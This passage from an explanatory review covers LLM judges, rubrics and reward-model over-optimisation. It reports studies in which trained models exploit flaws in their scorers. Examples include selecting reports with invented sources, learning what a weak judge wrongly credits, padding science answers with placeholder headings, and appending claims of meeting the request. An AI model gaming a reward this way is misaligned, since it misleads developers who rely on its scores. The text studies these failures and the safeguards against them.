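| Research reports in Chinese | 55% | 71% | 63% | 70% |
| Research reports in Chinese and English | 42% | 48% | 42% | 47% |
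| Scientific surveys, structure | 55% | 62% | 61% | 49% |
| Scientific surveys, content | 58% | 49% | 54% | 53% |
| Clinical reviews, insight | 52% | 48% | 50% | 50% |
| Creative writing | 58% | 58% | – | – |
| Whether a worked answer is correct | 55% | 55% | 82% | 78% |

Chen and colleagues report that references raised average accuracy from 53.3% to 58.7%, more than rubrics did. Most of that gain comes from the last row, where the reference is the correct answer and the judge only has to check whether the worked answer matches it. A research report has no such answer. On the five tasks that involve neither answer keys nor creative writing, references raised average accuracy only from 52.2% to 54.1%, while rubrics raised it to 55.5%.

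Some of the 16-point gain from rubrics on the Chinese reports probably comes from breaking ties rather than from better judgement. By the earlier estimate, GPT-4o-mini without a rubric tied about 41% of pairs and was right on about 65% of the rest. With a rubric, it was right on 69% of all pairs. Scoring several qualities makes equal totals less likely, so the judge could have gained most of those points without getting better at telling reports apart. The experts had also scored these reports on four named qualities and combined the scores with weights, so a rubric that lists the same qualities shows the judge how the experts reached their verdicts.

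The annotators had scored the creative writing for creativity, style and emotional effect. Giving judges a rubric changed their accuracy by only 0.2 points. A rubric can tell a judge to consider originality, but that doesn't help if the judge can't recognise it.

Judges given both a rubric and a reference scored 57.9% on average, slightly less than with a reference alone. On the structure of scientific surveys, they did worse with both than with no help. Qwen3-Max scored 80% with the rubric, 82% with the reference and 50% with both. Inputs too long for a judge count as errors, and adding a rubric and a reference to several very long surveys makes the input more likely to be too long. The extra material may also distract a judge even when the input fits.

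### Judges that look things up

Looking things up helped the human annotators in the Skywork project, and a model judge can do it too if it has a search tool. In *OpenReward*, Hu, Shi and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to search Wikipedia, scientific papers and medical literature before choosing between two answers. The model decides what to look up, reads the results, and can then search again.

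When the training reward depended only on the verdict, the model stopped searching and guessed from what it had already learned. Adding points for suitable searches, whether or not the verdict was right, made it search far too much. Giving those points only for correct verdicts worked better.

The trained model picked the right answer in 91.3% of pairs, compared with 68.0% for a similar model trained on the same pairs without search. Prompting existing models to use search tools helped less, raising GPT-4o from 54.1% to 62.8% and Claude Opus 4.1 from 58.3% to 63.2%. So a judge seems to need both access to evidence and training in how to use it.

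These are large gains in detection, but the labels aren't human preferences. To make each pair, a language model answered a question twice, once with a source document and once from memory, and the answer written with the document counted as better. DeepSeek-V3.1, judging without tools, agreed with this label in only 33% of the medical pairs. Guessing would have scored 50%, so it evidently favoured the answers written from memory. Hu and colleagues' model may partly have learned to find the source document and choose the answer that resembles it. The answers averaged only about 600 tokens, and checking a full report would take many more searches.

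### Training on rubric scores

A rubric can help with detection too, if its criteria contain facts. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a question about how much sodium bicarbonate a patient with dangerously acidic blood should get in the first four hours. One criterion is that the answer recommends about 150 milliequivalents. A judge that can't work out the right dose can still check for that number. It would have to work out the dose if the criterion were something like "the response contains correct information".

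Gunjal and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical conversations from HealthBench, using a language model to score its answers in different ways. They then tested it on other HealthBench conversations.

| How the judge scored answers during training | HealthBench score |
| --- | --- |
| A rating from 1 to 10 | 23.9% |
| A rating from 1 to 10, given a reference answer | 31.7% |
| With a rubric that a language model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0% |
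| With a rubric that a language model wrote from a reference answer | 35.9% |
| With a rubric written by people | 34.8% |

HealthBench favours rubrics because it scores answers against rubrics that physicians wrote. Gunjal and colleagues also found gains on a multiple-choice science test, but these were smaller, with a relative improvement of at most 7% over plain ratings. The results suggest that much of a rubric's value comes from the knowledge used to write it. Rubrics that a language model wrote with access to reference answers did about as well as human-written ones, while rubrics written without those answers did worse. A fixed list of general criteria also did worse than rubrics written for each request.

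The weights seem to have mattered less. Removing the labels that marked criteria as essential, important or optional raised the score from 37.2% to 38.8%, while keeping only the essential criteria lowered it to 34.9%. These results fit the idea that deciding what to check is harder than deciding how much each item counts. The judge may also have weighted the criteria sensibly on its own. In the most successful version of the method, the judge read all the criteria and gave one overall rating, instead of the score being added up from fixed weights.

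Rubrics can also supplement automatic checks. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey, describes researchers who used automatic checks for questions with definite answers and rubrics for open-ended ones, and got better results than with either alone. Other researchers used rubrics to penalise faulty steps in mathematical solutions whose final answers were right.

### What does a list leave out?

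Training on a rubric can make answers worse in ways that the rubric doesn't cover. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on medical questions and had three leading language models compare its answers with the original model's. The judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions when they used the rubrics, but preferred the original on 78.4% when they didn't. Without the rubrics, they rated the trained model's answers as more complete but less accurate, less relevant and much less concise.

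The rubrics' content may explain why. In a sample of about 13,000 criteria, 90.2% of the weight rewarded an answer for containing something, such as a fact or a disclaimer. Only 8.6% went to checking that claims were true or that something unwanted was absent. Listing what a good answer should mention is easier than foreseeing every way it could mislead or ramble. No people judged these answers, so we can't be sure that patients or doctors would agree with the verdicts given without rubrics, though an answer with more false claims is hard to defend as an improvement.

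Judges also make mistakes on individual criteria. GPT-4o-mini agreed with the majority verdict of the three leading models on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of scientific ones, while a stronger judge agreed on about 92% of both. In about a third of the wrongly credited cases that Mahmoud and colleagues analysed, the criterion had several requirements and the judge gave credit even though the answer missed one. Splitting such criteria further might prevent some of these errors.

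Splitting a judgement helps less when quality depends on how the parts of a text fit together. A rubric can include "no section contradicts another", but that doesn't make contradictions easier to find. A weighted sum of scores also can't represent how qualities affect each other. A judge that reads the criteria and gives one overall rating can take these effects into account, but then nobody can see how much each criterion counted.

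Experts also disagree about how much each quality matters, so any single set of weights will seem wrong to some of them. Writing a rubric for each request solves part of this problem, because it can give a legal analysis and a travel guide different priorities. Lv and colleagues' results support that approach, since their general rubric did no better than guessing. But two readers can make the same request and want different things.

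Rubrics can also differ between readers. Lv and colleagues mention two methods for personalizing them, P-GenRM and P-Check. P-GenRM derives a rubric from a person's earlier preferences. How much this helps depends on how much readers differ in the weight they give each criterion. Eldagla and colleagues found that learning personal weights brought almost no benefit in the chatbot data they studied. Specialists judging reports in their own field may differ more, but each can label only a few pairs of long reports, so asking them for their priorities might be quicker than inferring them.

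A written rubric lets a reader see the weights and change them. For example, someone planning to use the report on common failures to repair a network could raise the penalty for technical errors from 2 to 20, which is more than the weights of the report's four most important criteria combined. The higher penalty would make a difference only if the scoring model detected the errors.

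## Is good average accuracy enough when a model is trained on the score?

A reward model's average accuracy is measured on pairs chosen in advance, but training favours whichever outputs the model scores highest, including those it scores highly by mistake. If a mistake raises the score enough, training can produce more outputs that trigger it, however rare they were in the test set. To be reliable enough for training, a score therefore has to be accurate on the outputs it ranks highest, which average accuracy hardly measures.

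### A rare flaw with a top score

Suppose a judge picks the better of two ordinary research reports 95% of the time. Suppose also that one report in a thousand cites a long list of invented sources, and the judge gives that report its highest score because the list looks like thorough research. Only about 2 in every 1,000 random pairs include such a report, so getting all of them wrong lowers the judge's accuracy from 95% to 94.8%. A test set of ordinary size wouldn't reveal the difference.

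Now a developer has a language model write $n$ reports and keeps the one with the highest score, a procedure called best-of-n sampling. It returns a report with invented sources whenever the pool contains one:

| Reports in the pool | Chance that the winner has invented sources |
| --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.2% |
| 16 | 1.6% |
| 100 | 10% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 5,000 | 99% |

Reinforcement learning can do the same without a pool. With the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model, the language model maximises its reward by multiplying each output's original probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescaling, where $r$ is the output's score and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty. If reports with invented sources score two points above all others, their share rises from 0.1% to 5% when $\beta$ is 0.5, and to 96% when $\beta$ is 0.2. A stronger penalty limits the damage, but it also limits what the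 model learns from accurate scores.

Ordinary noise does much less harm. Suppose that true quality and the judge's errors both follow bell curves and are unrelated. A judge that is right on two thirds of pairs, about the best so far on research reports, then has a correlation of 0.5 with true quality. Picking the output it scores highest from a pool gives, on average, half the improvement that a perfect judge would give, and larger pools keep helping. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) proved that noise of this kind makes outputs improve less than their scores suggest but can't make them worse. Quality can fall only if the errors follow some other pattern. For example, a reward model might learn from short answers that longer is better and still apply that rule to very long ones.

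### The over-optimisation curve

Over-optimisation means raising a score so far that the outputs get worse. To measure it without paying for many human labels, Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human labellers. It labelled 100,000 comparisons, which they used to train smaller reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised outputs for a smaller model's score and tracked how the large model scored them.

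Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence, which measures how far the language model has moved from its starting point. (It is the average of the log ratio in the drift penalty.) The improvement in the large model's score followed

$$R = d\,(a - b\,d) \quad \text{for best-of-n}, \qquad R = d\,(a - b \log d) \quad \text{for reinforcement learning}$$

where $a$ and $b$ depend on the reward model. Best-of-n peaks at $d = a/2b$, and at twice that distance the whole improvement is gone. With reinforcement learning, it is gone at about 2.7 times the peak distance. Gao and colleagues chose the first formula using pools of up to 1,000 outputs, then confirmed it on pools of up to 60,000.

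The decline was slower with larger reward models and with more comparisons. Below about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than guessing. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the second formula also fits methods that don't train a separate reward model, and that correcting for length didn't prevent the decline.

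Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used a much larger stand-in for people, with 70 billion parameters, and trained reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion. They asked how much improvement $M$ comparisons can support, and proved that under their assumptions it is at most

$$\sigma \sqrt{2 \min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

Here $\sigma$ is the spread of quality among outputs, $K$ is the KL divergence the developer allows, and $p$ is the share of possible outputs that could answer a given request. Once $K$ exceeds the logarithm, further optimisation can't raise the limit and may do harm. More data raises the limit very slowly. With $p = 1$, going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises it by 38%.

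In Aouad and colleagues' experiments, the best achievable quality also grew about this slowly between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The proof assumes that knowing one output's quality doesn't help predict another's, so the limit needn't hold if preferences are compact, with a few qualities explaining people's choices. The slow growth in the experiments is harder to dismiss, because those reward models could generalise and were tested on new requests. But the experiments selected among ready-made responses and didn't train a language model.

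Both studies treat the large reward model's scores as correct by definition, so they leave out the mistakes that annotators share. Gao and colleagues name this omission as their main limitation.

### Why a more accurate reward model can teach less

A reward model can rank every pair correctly and still train a language model poorly. Suppose three reports deserve scores of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, and a reward model gives them 0.50, 0.51 and 0.52. The order is correct, but reinforcement learning depends on the size of the differences, so training on these scores would change the language model little.

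Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, proved that the time needed to improve the outputs by a fixed amount grows at least in proportion to $V^{-1/3}$, where $V$ is the variance of the scores over outputs the language model is likely to write. Cutting the variance to an eighth doubles this minimum time. They then trained a 2.8-billion-parameter language model with several reward models, using another reward model as the true standard:

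| Reward model | Variance of scores | Accuracy on the language model's own outputs | Accuracy on outputs from a public dataset |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trained only on the language model's outputs | 0.63 | 66% | 63% |
| Trained on half of each | 0.56 | 64% | 76% |
| Trained only on the public dataset | 0.31 | 59% | 76% |
| Perfect ranking, compressed scores | 0.11 | 100% | 100% |

The perfect ranking improved true quality more slowly than less accurate reward models. After one pass through the training requests, improvement had a correlation of 0.83 with variance and −0.51 with accuracy on the public dataset. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, 0.94. These correlations come from only a handful of reward models, one of which was built to demonstrate the effect. Accuracy matters more as training goes on, because quality levelled off sooner with the imperfect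 reward models and could then fall.

Best-of-n uses only the order of the scores, so a perfectly accurate reward model is always best for it. Some reinforcement learning methods divide the scores by their spread within each group of outputs, which should undo a uniform compression. But rescaling can't help when a judge gives every output in the group the same score. By the earlier estimate, GPT-4o-mini tied about 41% of pairs of Chinese research reports, so its scores would often provide no training signal.

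### Do benchmark scores predict training results?

*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that among the top reward models, those with higher scores on the original RewardBench produced worse language models. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) built a harder test and checked whether its scores predicted how well reward models work both for picking answers and for training. For the first check, they had 113 reward models pick the best of 16 answers to questions in areas such as mathematics, coding and general knowledge. The reward models' benchmark scores had a correlation of 0.87 with the quality of their picks.

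The link was much weaker for reinforcement learning, which they tried with 17 reward models. Very low benchmark scores predicted poor results, but reward models scoring anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 produced about equally good language models. Results dropped sharply when the reward model came from a different model family than the language model it was training, or had been trained on different requests, even if it scored near the top of the benchmark. Malik and colleagues conclude that accuracy is necessary but not sufficient, and advise developers to copy a good reward model's training recipe rather than use the model itself. None of their tasks resembles writing a research report, so the 0.87 may not hold for long-form outputs.

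### What went wrong in training on rubrics

In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) saw the same rise and fall when they trained models on rubrics for open-ended medical and science questions. GPT-4o-mini scored the answers during training. Every 20 steps, Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs 20 times as much to run, scored answers to a separate set of questions. With an 8-billion-parameter model, the score Claude gave on medical questions peaked at 31% around step 240 and then declined, while the score GPT-4o-mini gave kept rising to 72%. On science questions, the score from Claude fell from 67.5% to about 46% by step 600. By then the answers were mostly repeated headings and placeholder lists, and every science answer reached the length limit.

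Mahmoud and colleagues found that a language model trained with GPT-4o-mini as the judge increasingly learned what the judge would wrongly accept. At each checkpoint, they took the criteria for which an answer had just started to earn credit and measured the share for which all three of their leading models rejected that credit. The share rose during training from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions.

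A similar problem occurs in creative writing. *Writing-Zero* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports that models trained on a single score often append long explanations of how well the text meets the user's request, even when it doesn't.

### Which safeguards worked?

A better judge helped most with errors in applying the rubric. When Mahmoud and colleagues replaced GPT-4o-mini with a stronger open model, the share of wrongly credited criteria stayed between 15% and 28% and didn't grow. On HealthBench, the medical model trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and then lost a quarter of its gain, while the one trained with the stronger judge kept improving to the end. The stronger judge didn't fix the rubrics' omissions. When leading models compared medical answers without a rubric, they still rated those from the model trained with the stronger judge 0.95 points worse than the untrained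 model's on a seven-point scale. They rated answers from the model trained with the weak judge 2.26 points worse.

Stopping training at the right time also helps, but the training score doesn't show when to stop, because it keeps rising. Mahmoud and colleagues found a signal that needs no outside judge. They let the language model write answers with the rubric in view, then measured how much less likely it would be to write the same answers without the rubric. This gap shrinks as the model learns to meet the rubric's criteria without seeing them. In all four main runs, the gap was smallest within 100 steps of the point where the three leading models' score peaked.

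Yang, Guo and colleagues kept the cheap judge but ignored a random 30% to 50% of the rubric's criteria at each training step, so that a trick that satisfies one criterion wouldn't raise the score every time. On science questions, dropping half the criteria raised the average score Claude gave the model's answers late in training from 50.4% to 57.4%. Scores still fell 16 points from their peak, compared with 21.5 without the change. Dropping similar criteria together worked better than dropping them at random, while putting more weight on the most informative criteria did worse than leaving the rubric unchanged. Claude also graded with rubrics, which were written separately for the test questions, so it could miss flaws that those rubrics leave out. *RubricArmor* (2026) instead proposes repairing a rubric's defects before training starts.

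For creative writing, Jia and colleagues replaced the single score with an LLM judge that writes a critique of two texts before scoring both. During training, the judge compares each new text with another that the same model has just written. They report that the model trained this way resisted reward hacking (gaining score without gaining quality) much better than one trained on a single score.

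### Does length make exploitation easier?

None of these experiments tests this, because none varies output length while keeping the task and the judge the same. The science answers that reached the length limit show that exploitation can make outputs longer, which is a different claim. Answers also grew longer in the study by Mahmoud and colleagues, but the rubrics rewarded covering more points.

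Length plausibly matters because a longer output has more places where a scoring error could occur. Suppose each paragraph has a 1 in 1,000 chance of containing something that wins the top score by mistake. The chance of at least one such paragraph is 26% in a pool of 100 three-paragraph answers and 99.8% in a pool of 100 sixty-paragraph reports. Longer texts also give a judge more to check. However, one misleading paragraph may affect the score of a long report much less than that of a short answer.

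A developer could find out by training the same model on the same questions and rubrics, once with answers limited to 500 tokens and once with a limit of 5,000, and comparing how soon a stronger judge's score starts to fall. People would need to check some of the longer answers, since the stronger judge may also miss more problems in them.

### The case for training on an imperfect score

An imperfect score can still improve long outputs. *LongWriter-Zero* (Wu, Bai et al., 2025) trained a 32-billion-parameter model to write texts of up to 14,000 tokens. It combined a writing score from a reward model trained on human comparisons with scores for suitable length and for format. The format score also penalised repetition, because a model could otherwise reach the target length by repeating nearly the same paragraph. The paper put all three scores on the same scale so that none would dominate.

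The model's rating against six other models rose throughout training. The judge that produced this rating was built on the same language model as the writing reward model, so the human evaluation is better evidence. In it, three annotators preferred the trained model's texts overall to those of two much larger models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-235B. *Writing-RL* (2025) also reports large gains in long-form writing for models of 7 and 14 billion parameters trained with comparisons between pairs of texts as the reward.

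Wu, Bai and colleagues didn't penalise drift, but they trained for only 150 steps. That fits Gao and colleagues' finding that a drift penalty had much the same effect on quality as stopping early. Wu, Bai and colleagues' reward also didn't account for detailed factual accuracy, so their result supports training on a learned score for style and structure but not for facts.

To go further without over-optimising, a developer can collect new human labels on the latest outputs and retrain the reward model. Gao and colleagues worked out the benefit from their formula. If training covers a distance $d$ in $k$ equal stages, with a new reward model for each, the total improvement is

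$$k \cdot \frac{d}{k}\left(a - b \log \frac{d}{k}\right) = d\,(a - b \log d + b \log k)$$

The peak is then $k$ times as far out and $k$ times as high. This result assumes that every new reward model is as good as the first and that the distances add up, so it can't hold for large $k$.

New labels help because training makes rare flaws common. In the first example, only 2 in 1,000 pairs included a report with invented sources. If half of the model's reports have invented sources after the first stage, half of the new pairs will contain exactly one such report, and annotators who notice can teach the reward model to penalise the flaw. At 25 minutes per pair, 2,000 new comparisons would take about 830 hours. Checking sources would take longer, but if annotators don't do it, the new labels will repeat the judge's mistake.
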